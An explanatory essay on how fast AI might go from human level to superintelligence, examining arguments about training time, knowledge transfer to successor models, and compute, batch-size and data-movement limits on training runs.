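# Takeoff speed after human-level AI: training time and the transfer of knowledge to successor systems

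## What takeoff speed means and how an AI system comes to know things

Takeoff speed is how quickly, in calendar time, AI capability rises from human level to superintelligence. A human-level AI system can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, including AI research. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

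Takeoff speed matters mostly because people need time to react. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect that in a slow takeoff the wider public would see the danger as imminent, and that work on AI safety could then grow perhaps hundreds of times larger. In a fast takeoff, far less of that work would get done.

### Takeoff, arrival and spread

The best-known ranges for the time between a human-level machine and a radically superintelligent one come from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate takeoff months to years, and a slow takeoff decades to centuries. These ranges leave gaps (three weeks is neither fast nor moderate), and other writers use different ranges. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast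 if it takes days, weeks or months and slow if it takes years or decades, so a two-year takeoff that Bostrom would call moderate is slow by their definition.

Some definitions measure a different stretch altogether. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, starts the clock much earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and stops it at 100%. The median result of Davidson's simulations for that interval was about three years. For the later stretch, the one Bostrom has in mind, Davidson's best guess was less than a year. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano looks at economic output instead. On Christiano's definition, takeoff is slow if the economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. As Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General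 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out, even that "slow" takeoff would be extremely rapid by historical standards. (Their study, for the research organization RAND, is itself a product of the technology: language models wrote most of the text and the researchers checked it.)

Human-level AI, the starting point for takeoff, is hard to pinpoint. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in use, from systems that can do most economically valuable work to systems that match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. AI abilities are also uneven. In one 2025 attempt to score models across ten areas of human cognition, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% and showed severe weakness in long-term memory. So a system may pass human level in mathematics years before it does in some more routine kind of work. The abilities that matter most for takeoff are those that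 let an AI system build a better one, which is why the definition of human-level AI given above includes AI research.

Forecasts of takeoff speed are separate from forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, which are called timelines. A person can expect human-level AI next year and still expect the takeoff that follows to last a decade. Timelines have changed a great deal. AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the answer a year before. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers both arrival and takeoff, with milestones from the full automation of coding up to superintelligence. When the group published it in December 2025, the model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected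 less help from AI in AI research before that point. Timelines and takeoff speed are still related. In Davidson's simulations, takeoff tends to be faster when human-level AI is easy to build, partly because less extra computation separates the weaker systems from the stronger ones.

Takeoff is also different from the spread of AI through the economy. Factories took decades to reorganize around electricity, and productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But Sarma and colleagues also describe a case in which capability advances quickly inside a laboratory while shops, hospitals and ministries change little. That would be a fast takeoff with slow diffusion, and outsiders would have trouble seeing it.

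### The loop behind an intelligence explosion

The classic argument that AI might shoot past human level comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities. Such a machine could therefore design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Laid out as a loop, the idea runs like this:

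1. People build system 1, which is better than people at designing AI.
2. System 1 builds system 2, which is better than anything people could have designed, and so better than system 1.
3. System 2 is a better designer again, and builds system 3.

The argument depends on its second step. Chalmers reasons that people designed system 1, so a designer that can beat the best human design can beat system 1. Chalmers adds the condition that each machine actually does what it is capable of, which war, lack of motivation or a deliberate ban could all prevent. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems. Chalmers accepts this for simplicity, but critics may dispute it.

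Good's argument doesn't specify how long each turn of the loop takes. If each turn took thirty years, every step of his reasoning could be true and the "explosion" would still last for centuries. Chalmers therefore distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", and either could happen without the other. In a speed explosion, faster processors make the designers faster, so each design cycle is shorter than the last.

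Bostrom puts a rate on the loop with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort comes mainly from people at first, and mainly from the system itself after a point that Bostrom calls the crossover. If effort then rises in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance stays fixed, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, intelligence grows even faster.

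*Superintelligence 6* argues that the crossover probably wouldn't come so easily, and gives an example. Suppose Google makes its search 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its work time, so its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is far too weak to start runaway improvement. The loop needs AI that does most of the work of AI research, and how soon AI will do that is a large part of the dispute over takeoff.

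Another gap in Bostrom's equation, which has had less attention, is that it has no term for the time spent waiting for a new system. Intelligence grows smoothly in the equation, but AI developers get a new system only after they have trained it. Davidson's simulations also leave out the lags in training and deploying AI. Davidson acknowledges this and adjusted the final estimates by eye to allow for them.

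### How a model is made

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a question, into numbers, repeatedly multiplies and adds them, and turns the result into an output. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. A large model has many billions of weights, which hold what it has learned.

Developers first decide how many weights the network will have, how its layers connect, and what data to train it on. Then they set the weights to random numbers. At this point the network contains no knowledge and produces gibberish.

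Pretraining comes next, and for a language model it consists of predicting text. The computer shows the network a passage, and the network gives a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. Take the passage "The capital of France is". An untrained network might give "Paris" a probability of one in many thousands. A partly trained one might give it 2%. The computer scores the miss with a number called the loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right word. At 2% the loss is about 3.9, and at 90% it is about 0.1. For each weight, the computer then works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and nudges the weight the helpful way:

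new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

One nudge has almost no effect, but developers repeat the process over trillions of words, and the network gets better at prediction. To predict well across textbooks, court rulings, computer code and arguments between strangers, it has to learn a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning. The fact about Paris ends up spread across the weights without any programmer entering it.

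A pretrained model is good at continuing text and rather poor at doing what a user wants. Post-training, the later stages of training, changes that. Developers train the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task such as a proof or a programming job, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Good foresaw something close to this. The first ultraintelligent machine, Good thought, would probably contain a vast artificial neural network, and would learn from positive and negative reinforcement under instruction much like a child's. (Others have gone further and argued that intelligence cannot do without such experience, so that every new machine needs a long education.)

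Developers then test the model for ability and for dangerous behaviour, and may give it more post-training. If the results satisfy them, they load the weights onto servers, where the model answers requests.

A training run is a continuous stretch of adjusting weights, in either pretraining or post-training. Developers measure it in days and in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic.

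Training a model changes its weights, but running it does not. Everyday intuition about learning is most wrong here, because a person cannot do a month's work without being changed by it, while a model can. As it works, the model can use whatever text is in its context, such as the user's request, documents, and its own notes, so it may seem to learn a great deal during a project. But its weights are the same on the last day as on the first, and everything in the context is lost when the context is gone, unless somebody saves the notes for later use or trains the model on them.

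Pretraining also weakens one argument for a fast takeoff. Bostrom suggested that a human-level machine able to read very fast could make a sudden leap just by reading the internet. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why such a machine would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. The commenter was right about language models, which do most of their reading in pretraining, before they can do much else. A future human-level model built the same way would have little left to gain from reading the internet.

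### Copies, continued training and successors

A model stores what it learned in training as a set of numbers, so developers can do things with that knowledge that no teacher can do with a pupil's. People often confuse these operations with one another.

They can copy it. A copy is another running instance with identical weights, so it starts with everything the original learned in training. It does not have the original's current context unless someone passes that along too. Copying increases the number of systems available to work without making any of them more capable. That can still matter a great deal, and Davidson's measure of takeoff accounts for it. Under that measure, AI can "readily automate" a task only when it is good enough at the task and there is enough computing hardware to run the copies needed to replace the people doing it.

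They can also train it further, which changes its existing weights. The model usually keeps most of what it knew and gains new skills or knowledge. Copies already running elsewhere stay the same until someone gives them the new weights.

Developers can also replace an AI system with a successor, a later and better system with different weights and perhaps a different design. They can make one by training the existing system further, or by starting again from random numbers with a new design or better methods. A successor that starts from random numbers has none of the old system's knowledge in its weights at first. Developers often can't simply copy the old weights into a new design, because the effect of each weight depends on its place among the others.

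Company announcements can blur these distinctions. In February 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". This is impossible if taken literally. An earlier version of a model can help people make a later version, but the two have different weights.

The same applies to Good's loop, in which system 1 builds a successor, system 2. A million copies of system 1 might finish the design of system 2 in an afternoon, but system 2 would still need its weights. The speed of the loop therefore depends on how long each new system must train before it can take over the work, and on how much of what the old system learned the new one can inherit.

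## The argument that machines must learn from experience

Some people think each new AI system will take so long to train that a rapid takeoff is impossible. Jeff Hawkins gave a short version of this argument in 2008, when the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* asked a group of technologists and scientists about the "singularity", the idea that machines will one day improve themselves faster than people can follow. Hawkins had founded the handheld-computer company Palm Computing and was then developing computer memory systems modelled on the human neocortex at another company, Numenta.

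In *IEEE Spectrum*'s special report on the singularity (2008), Glenn Zorpette described a version of Good's loop in which each generation of machines produces the next in days or weeks instead of years or decades. Hawkins answered that this "will never happen" because, in his view, intelligence comes largely from experience and training, not just from brain size or algorithms. Luke Muehlhauser's *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of such objections, quotes more of the answer. Hawkins goes on to argue that machines, like people, will need training in particular fields, which takes time and careful attention to what the machine should know.

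Hawkins expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly. His second reason for rejecting runaway growth was that exponential growth uses up matter, energy and time. He thought a computer that designed better computers might speed up progress for a while, but that computers can only get so big and fast. He may well be right, but these limits determine where growth stops, and Muehlhauser replied that the physical limits are very far away. Only the argument about training bears on how fast AI would improve before reaching them.

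### From the child machine to the head hardware architect

The idea that a thinking machine would need schooling is about as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) guessed that a program able to pass for a person in a typed conversation would need about a billion binary digits. He could write about a thousand digits a day. At that rate, sixty programmers would need fifty years, even if they discarded nothing. So he proposed writing a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would be much simpler, and then educating it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets.

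Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that educating a child machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He also expected to teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another, so each design has to be taught before anyone can tell whether it is better than the last. Turing didn't apply this to machines that design machines, but if teaching each design takes as long as educating a person, testing ten of them one after another would take ten times that long.

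A reader drew much the same conclusion in the 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The reader argued that if an AI helped to design better hardware and a new AI ran on it, the new AI would not be fully capable at once. People need 16 years to develop their full fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and 20 more to build up the knowledge and practised skill of a head hardware architect. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, reached that level by 24, but the reader thought that computers were simpler then and that 24 years would no longer be enough. Fast reading would not solve the problem either, because people learn their trade from practice, setbacks and reflection.

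The total of 36 years is a poor guide to how long a machine would need, since it includes growing a body, sleeping and going on holiday. Twenty years of full-time work come to roughly 40,000 hours. A machine that never stopped would finish them in under five years at human speed, and in 17 days at a hundred times human speed. Hawkins himself expected intelligent machines to think up to a million times faster than brains and to read whole libraries in minutes. The point about practice is harder to answer, because a machine that thinks faster still has to wait just as long for a factory to make its chips.

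### Four premises

Hawkins stated two premises and relied on two more. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Ability comes mostly from learning, not from design.
2. This learning takes a long time on the calendar.
3. A successor must do the learning afresh.
4. Large gains in ability need a successor.

Every large gain therefore takes a long time, and takeoff is slow.

If a machine needed 20 years of training before it could do AI research as well as a person, and nobody could speed up that training, both of Hawkins's stated premises would hold. But the 20 years would come before human-level AI existed, so they would delay its arrival without slowing the takeoff, which would begin when the training ended.

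On the day a machine finishes training as a researcher, its owners could copy its weights onto 100,000 servers and put 100,000 trained researchers to work, though none would be cleverer than the original. A large gain in ability may not need a successor if the researchers can extend the existing machine by adding memory, moving it to faster chips or training it further. If a successor is needed, but the researchers can pass on most of what the old machine knew, it might need only a few months to learn the rest. Another 20 years of training would be necessary only if large gains required a new machine and that machine had to learn everything from the beginning.

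Invented numbers can show how much depends on each premise. Suppose designing a machine takes one month, and the takeoff needs three successors, one after another.

| Assumption | Wait for each successor | Time from human level to the third |
|---|---|---|
| All four premises hold | 1 month of design, 20 years of schooling | about 60 years |
| Ability comes mostly from design | 1 month of design, almost no schooling | about 3 months |
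| Learning is quick | 1 month of design, 1 month of schooling | 6 months |
| Successors inherit most of what they need | 1 month of design, 6 months of schooling | 21 months |
| Researchers can extend the existing machine | no successor needed | as long as the upgrades take |

The premise that learning takes "a long time" also needs a number. If each generation of machines needed 20 years of training, takeoff would be slow by any definition. If each needed three months, four generations could follow within a year, and Hawkins's argument would show only that takeoff takes months rather than days.

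Hawkins had earlier written that engineers could copy a trained machine as often as they liked, and that developers could combine one machine's trained vision with another's trained hearing without retraining from the bottom up. This seems to conflict with his answer to *IEEE Spectrum*. The two positions are consistent if trained parts can be transferred only between machines of the same design, and a far more intelligent machine would need a different design. Hawkins may have thought so, but he didn't argue for it in his answer to the magazine.

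### Chollet and Yudkowsky on experience

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a fuller case for the first premise in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that a mind has to develop together with its senses and surroundings, so tuning an agent's brain alone cannot raise its intelligence indefinitely, just as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't make a factory produce more. He points out that children who grow up outside human culture don't develop human intelligence, and can no longer acquire language when they return. He adds that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have learned a single language of fewer than 5,000 words, and would never have learned to read.

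One of Chollet's examples counts against the argument that machines must learn from experience. He asks what would happen to a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus, and doubts that it would even learn to use its eight limbs, because human brains come with built-in expectations about hands, mouths and eyes. If that's right, a good deal of human ability depends on the brain's design.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime proponent of the intelligence explosion, answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the dangers of advanced AI.) He responds to the example of the isolated children by comparing culture to light. The part of the human brain that handles vision has some innate structure but develops badly without light. Because nearly all children could see, there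 was no selection pressure for it to develop in darkness. If a tenth of our ancestors had grown up in total darkness, Yudkowsky thinks, humans could have evolved a way to develop vision without light, for instance by having the retina send the brain simple made-up shapes to practise on. Nearly all children also grew up with culture. So the fate of isolated children shows that human brains need culture to develop, but it is weak evidence that a machine built by engineers would need as much.

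I find this convincing for basic abilities that evolution could have built in.

It is weaker for reading, mathematics or chip design, which are too recent for evolution to have built in and which people learn from culture.

Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when you average over all possible problems. He takes this to mean that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that the average includes vast numbers of problems with no pattern in them, while the real world is full of patterns. His illustration is a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives:

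probability that the next flip is heads = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of one half. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a probability of one sixth. If the coin actually lands heads 73% of the time, the rule's estimate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points after a dozen flips and by about 3 after two hundred. A rule that always predicts 73% is right about this coin from the start, but badly wrong about a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. Laplace's rule works for both coins, but it needs a couple of hundred flips to become accurate.

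Yudkowsky accepts that any general learner needs some experience, but he denies that it must need a lot. Proving that a machine needs some experience doesn't prove that it needs thirty years rather than three days.

The example also weakens the contrast between learning and design. If a coin repeatedly lands heads, tails, tails, a person soon spots the pattern and predicts each flip almost perfectly. Laplace's rule never detects the pattern, and its estimated chance of heads converges to one third. Both learn about the coin only from the same flips, so the difference in how much they learn is entirely due to design. Even if Hawkins is right that ability comes from learning, a better design could still shorten the time a machine needs to learn.

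Chollet also argues that as science advances, researchers spend longer in education and specialize more narrowly. Yudkowsky says this happens because human brains can't hold all of that knowledge, and because knowledge can't be copied into a person, so every newborn has to start from scratch. If he's right, the long education of scientists is evidence against rapid AI progress only to the extent that new AI systems must start from scratch too.

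They also disagreed about how much a good brain is limited by its surroundings. Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but no new physical experiments. He guessed that progress might speed up only 50-fold, since the researchers would still have to wait for their computers. The figure isn't based on data, but in offering it Yudkowsky conceded a large part of Chollet's point, because a bottleneck that removes 95% of the speedup is severe. Even so, a 50-fold speedup would fit fifty years of research into one.

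### Content, architecture and sharing

Yudkowsky had already argued about the sources of ability with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson thought a capable mind owes most of its power to content, meaning the facts, skills and methods it has accumulated. He drew on the career of Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko searched for new rules of thumb in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Lenat came to believe that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He then spent decades on Cyc, a database of common knowledge that people entered largely by hand. Hanson admired the project and agreed with the lesson Lenat had drawn from Eurisko, that people overrate architecture, meaning the design of the learning system.

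Yudkowsky emphasized architecture. Chimpanzees and humans share most of their genes, and their brains have the same main parts, but only humans have travelled to the Moon. If fairly small changes in design made so much difference, a team that found the right design for an AI might quickly overtake everybody else without first collecting the world's content.

*Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes other explanations of the human lead over chimpanzees. Katja Grace suggests that people pulled ahead of other species because species share almost no useful information with each other. People do share it, so one group of people would have trouble pulling ahead of the rest in the same way. Another writer argues that chimpanzees had highly developed brains but lacked one ability, the use of symbols, so adding it made an enormous difference. Computers have always been able to use symbols. Muehlhauser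 answers that calculators handle symbols better than people do and have no power over the world, so symbols can't be the full explanation.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether AI systems of different designs could share content. Yudkowsky doubted it because AI projects at the time rarely exchanged what their systems had learned, and one program usually could not use another's internal workings. Hanson expected this to change as the technology matured, since new technologies tend to start in many incompatible forms and then settle on a few standards. Developers whose systems could share content would also have an advantage over those who did not share.

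Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions each support only part of Hawkins's argument. Hanson agreed that ability comes mostly from accumulated knowledge but thought that systems would be able to pass it on, in which case a successor would not have to relearn everything. Yudkowsky's doubts about sharing knowledge suggest that a radically new design might have to, but he expected a good design to learn fast.

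Language models have since provided some support for both views. Nearly all of their knowledge comes from text that people accumulated over centuries, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. But a general learning method extracted that knowledge from raw text, whereas Lenat's staff typed knowledge in as rules. A model can also be trained on text written by a model of a different design, so a good deal of knowledge can pass between models even when their weights are incompatible.

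### AlphaGo Zero

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by studying records of human games. *Mastering the Game of Go Without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned everything afresh, starting from random weights and the rules.

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Given a board position, its neural network assigned a probability to each possible move and estimated who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to search through 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually produced a better choice than the network's probabilities alone. Training then adjusted the network's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the search results and its estimates closer to the actual winner. The improved network made later searches stronger, which in turn produced better training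 examples.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which was stronger than the Lee Sedol version and had used human games.

Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side, since the program played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, he asked why a more general system could not surpass human understanding of science and reasoning in the same way. He noted that human civilization also had to teach itself, because there were no aliens to learn from.

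But AlphaGo Zero still needed experience. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play its 4.9 million games. The result fits rather well with Hawkins's premise that ability comes from learning, and it also fits the premise that a successor must learn afresh. However, it contradicts the premise that such learning takes a long time, at least for Go.

The network's design also mattered. Silver and colleagues trained several networks on the same set of games to measure the effect of each design change. Replacing the older type of network with a newer type, the residual network, improved the program by more than 600 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead should win about 97% of the time, so each change let the program learn far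 more from the same games.

Hanson doubted that this revealed much about general intelligence. In *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (2017), he pointed out that computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists and fit lines to data far better than any person can, but those tools hadn't brought human-level AI close. He expected AlphaGo Zero to be one more such useful tool, with many others still to find.

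Go is also unusually well suited to a machine that learns by practice. Its rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and every game ends with a clear result. A computer can simulate millions of games without waiting for events in the outside world. A hardware architect has no similar way to simulate whether a chip will sell.

Hanson's objection has lost some of its force since 2017. Language models now get similar practice on proofs and computer programs during post-training, so the method is no longer limited to board games. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, however, these models start with human knowledge. The objection holds up better for work that nobody can score quickly and reliably. AI research includes both kinds of work. A program can check in seconds whether a new piece of code runs faster, but researchers may wait weeks to find out whether a new training method works on a large model.

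### Many learners at once

Muehlhauser gives his own two-part reply to Hawkins in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*. He first argues that intelligence, if it means the power to achieve goals, doesn't necessarily need experience of the outside world. AlphaGo Zero later confirmed this for Go, where the rules contain everything a player needs to know. A machine would still have to learn the strength of a new alloy or the habits of a customer from measurements or from people.

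Muehlhauser then argues that even if Hawkins is right about experience, a superintelligent machine spread across the internet could learn through billions of sub-agents at the same time, and each could pass on what it learned to the others almost instantly. This challenges the premise that learning takes a long time. In one 40-hour week, a thousand agents together gather 40,000 hours of experience, as much as the head hardware architect gets in twenty years. Muehlhauser describes a machine that is already superintelligent, but copies of a human-level system could gather experience in the same way.

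Gathering experience is easier than combining it. People combine their abilities badly. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people in a single game, though they coordinated their moves in an online forum and had help from strong young players. Yudkowsky blames this sort of waste on the slowness of speech, and machines could exchange far more information. But they would still have to combine thousands of separate lessons in one set of weights without losing any.

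Some experience also can't be divided among many agents. A thousand agents can inspect a thousand bridges in a week, and if some of the bridges are old, they will learn a lot about how bridges age. But if the bridges all use a new kind of steel, none of the agents can find out in a week what the steel will look like after twenty years.

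## How long training takes and what limits its speed

Hawkins argued that training takes time, but he didn't say how much. For the kind of training that today's models go through, developers can work out the time fairly well before they start:

duration = computation needed ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved)

The last term allows for the time that chips spend waiting for data or for each other.

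To finish a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the chips must do about 1.2 × 10²² useful operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the developers achieve 40% of that speed, they need about 29 million chips. If someone then finds a method that needs half the computation, the same chips finish in 50 days.

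No known training run is close to this size. The largest in data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, is xAI's run for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On the same assumptions, 145,000 chips could complete that run in 100 days. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, runs would reach 10²⁹ FLOP a little over three years after Grok 4.

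Training an ordinary network takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word). Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the network makes its prediction, and in two more of each when the computer works out the slopes. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per weight, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. By that rule, 10²⁹ FLOP is enough to train a network of 29 trillion weights on 580 trillion tokens. A network twice as large also needs twice as much text, so it takes four times the computation.

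### Why more chips eventually stop helping

With 2.9 billion chips, the 100-day run would still take longer than the one day the formula gives, because training is a sequence of steps. In each step, the network processes a batch of text, the computer averages the slopes over the whole batch, and every weight changes once. The next step starts from the changed weights, so chips can share the work within a step but can't start step 500 until step 499 is finished.

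Developers can train a model in fewer steps by making each batch larger. A small batch gives only a rough estimate of which way to move the weights, much as a poll of twelve voters does for an election result. A larger batch gives a better estimate, so each step can safely move the weights further. But once the estimate is nearly right, adding more text to the batch barely improves it.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put this into a formula:

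improvement per step = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

The noise scale measures how much the slopes differ from one example to another, compared with the average slope. If the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, doubling the batch nearly doubles the improvement. If it is much larger, doubling it achieves almost nothing. Over a whole run, this becomes a trade-off between data and steps:

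data needed = minimum data × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

The critical batch size is roughly the noise scale averaged over the run. A few values show how sharply the returns fall:

| Batch size | Data processed, as a multiple of the minimum | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of critical | 1.1 | 11 |
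| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| A hundred times critical | 101 | 1.01 |

Increasing the batch size from the critical batch size to ten times that size requires about ten times as many chips and five and a half times as much computation, and cuts training time by 45%. Adding more chips after that would save less than another tenth of the time, however many were added.

McCandlish and his colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, including image recognition, Atari games and the video game Dota 2. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. That batch ranged from tens of thousands of pictures in image recognition to millions of moments of play in Dota 2. It also grew as a model improved, so a run can use more chips near its end than at its start. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports direct measurements on the OLMo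 language models, where the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. The researchers then trained a model of a billion weights with small batches at first and larger ones later, and it reached a slightly better loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps.

How the critical batch size changes with scale matters a great deal for future models. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data and hardly at all on model size. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, reached the same conclusion from hundreds of models. They also quote a fit by Zhang's group in which the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the data (with an exponent of 0.47). If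 that holds for much larger models, a hundred times as much data allows batches nearly nine times as large, but training still needs more than eleven times as many steps. So Hawkins has a point even if chips are unlimited, because with present methods a model that learns from more data needs a longer sequence of steps.

Better methods can loosen this limit. One is a better optimizer, the rule for turning slopes into changes to the weights. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports tests in which Muon, a recent optimizer, reached a given loss sooner than AdamW, the usual choice.

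The design of the network matters too. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of weights. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a model with 256 experts, 8 of which process each token. Each expert receives about 3% of the batch, or one million tokens from a batch of 32 million. The weights outside the experts, often less than a tenth of the total, still have to process the full batch.

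### Moving data between chips

Chips also have to exchange results within each training step. Developers can give each group of chips its own part of the batch, but the groups must then combine their gradients before the weights can change. Developers can also divide a layer's weights among several chips, which must then add up their partial results. Or they can put different layers on different chips, but later layers can't start until they receive the output of earlier ones.

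Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled all of these methods together. When developers spread a run over more chips, each chip does less arithmetic for every byte it receives, so it spends more time waiting for data. For a three-month run on H100s, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve starts to fall at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The 100-day run of 10²⁹ FLOP is well past that point, so its developers would need more than the 29 million chips calculated above.

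There is also a minimum duration that no number of chips can get around, because every multiplication and every message takes a few millionths of a second:

shortest duration = number of steps × 4 × number of blocks of layers × delay per operation

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take 100 blocks, a delay of nine millionths of a second and a batch of 4 million tokens as typical. Each block contains two large multiplications, and training goes through the network once forwards and once backwards, so the delay occurs four times per block and one step lasts at least 3.6 thousandths of a second. The 10²⁹ FLOP run has 145 million steps, so it takes at least about six days. This minimum rises with the square root of the computation and reaches three months at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

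Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that their estimated limits on computation could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred. The limits depend mainly on how fast batches can grow. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has reported much faster growth than they assumed. At that rate, an efficient three-month run could reach about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though they consider this rather optimistic. Faster links between chips would help less than faster batch growth.

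Money will probably run out first. At the rental prices of September 2024, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars.

### Why developers don't train for years

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains why it would be a mistake to train a model for five years, even if a longer run gives a better model. It considers a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline, who must decide when to buy chips and start training. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to run, but waiting gets the developer better chips for the same money.

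Suppose that chips improve at a rate of 28% a year. Someone who starts a five-year run today will end up with less computation than a rival who waits 17 months, buys better chips and trains for the remaining 43. The best moment to start comes when the gain from waiting another day exactly equals the loss of a day's training, which gives a simple rule:

longest useful run = 1 ÷ yearly rate of progress

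The rate here is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement. With better chips as the only kind of progress, the answer is about 3.6 years. Better training methods shorten it a lot, because a run is largely stuck with the methods it started with. In a later update, Epoch AI assumed that methods become three times as efficient each year and chips 1.35 times as cost-effective:

longest useful run = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 ÷ (1.10 + 0.30) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

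The 90% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 14 months.

Faster progress shortens the longest useful run. If AI researchers improved training methods thirtyfold a year instead of threefold, the same formula would give just over three months. On this argument, developers would shorten their runs when progress sped up, whereas Hawkins treated the length of training as fixed.

The rule depends on the developer's circumstances. A developer who expects a bigger budget next year has another reason to delay starting. Accounting for this lowers the 2022 estimate, which assumed slower progress in methods, to 6.5 months. A developer who can add new chips during a run has less reason to wait, and should train for about ten months according to a calculation that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026. Developers who rent chips can wait the longest, then train briefly on a great many. Breakdowns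 also favour short runs. When Meta trained its OPT language models, failures stopped a cluster of 128 machines every day or two.

Epoch AI collected training times for 38 models released since 2020, each among the five largest language models of its time. Training times grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If that trend continues, they will reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Working backwards from May 2027 gives training runs of about four and a half months in mid-2025 and seven and a half months at the end of 2026.

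Epoch AI's figures don't separate pretraining from reinforcement learning, so they don't show which one explains the longer runs. This matters because reinforcement learning on long tasks has to wait for each attempt to finish.

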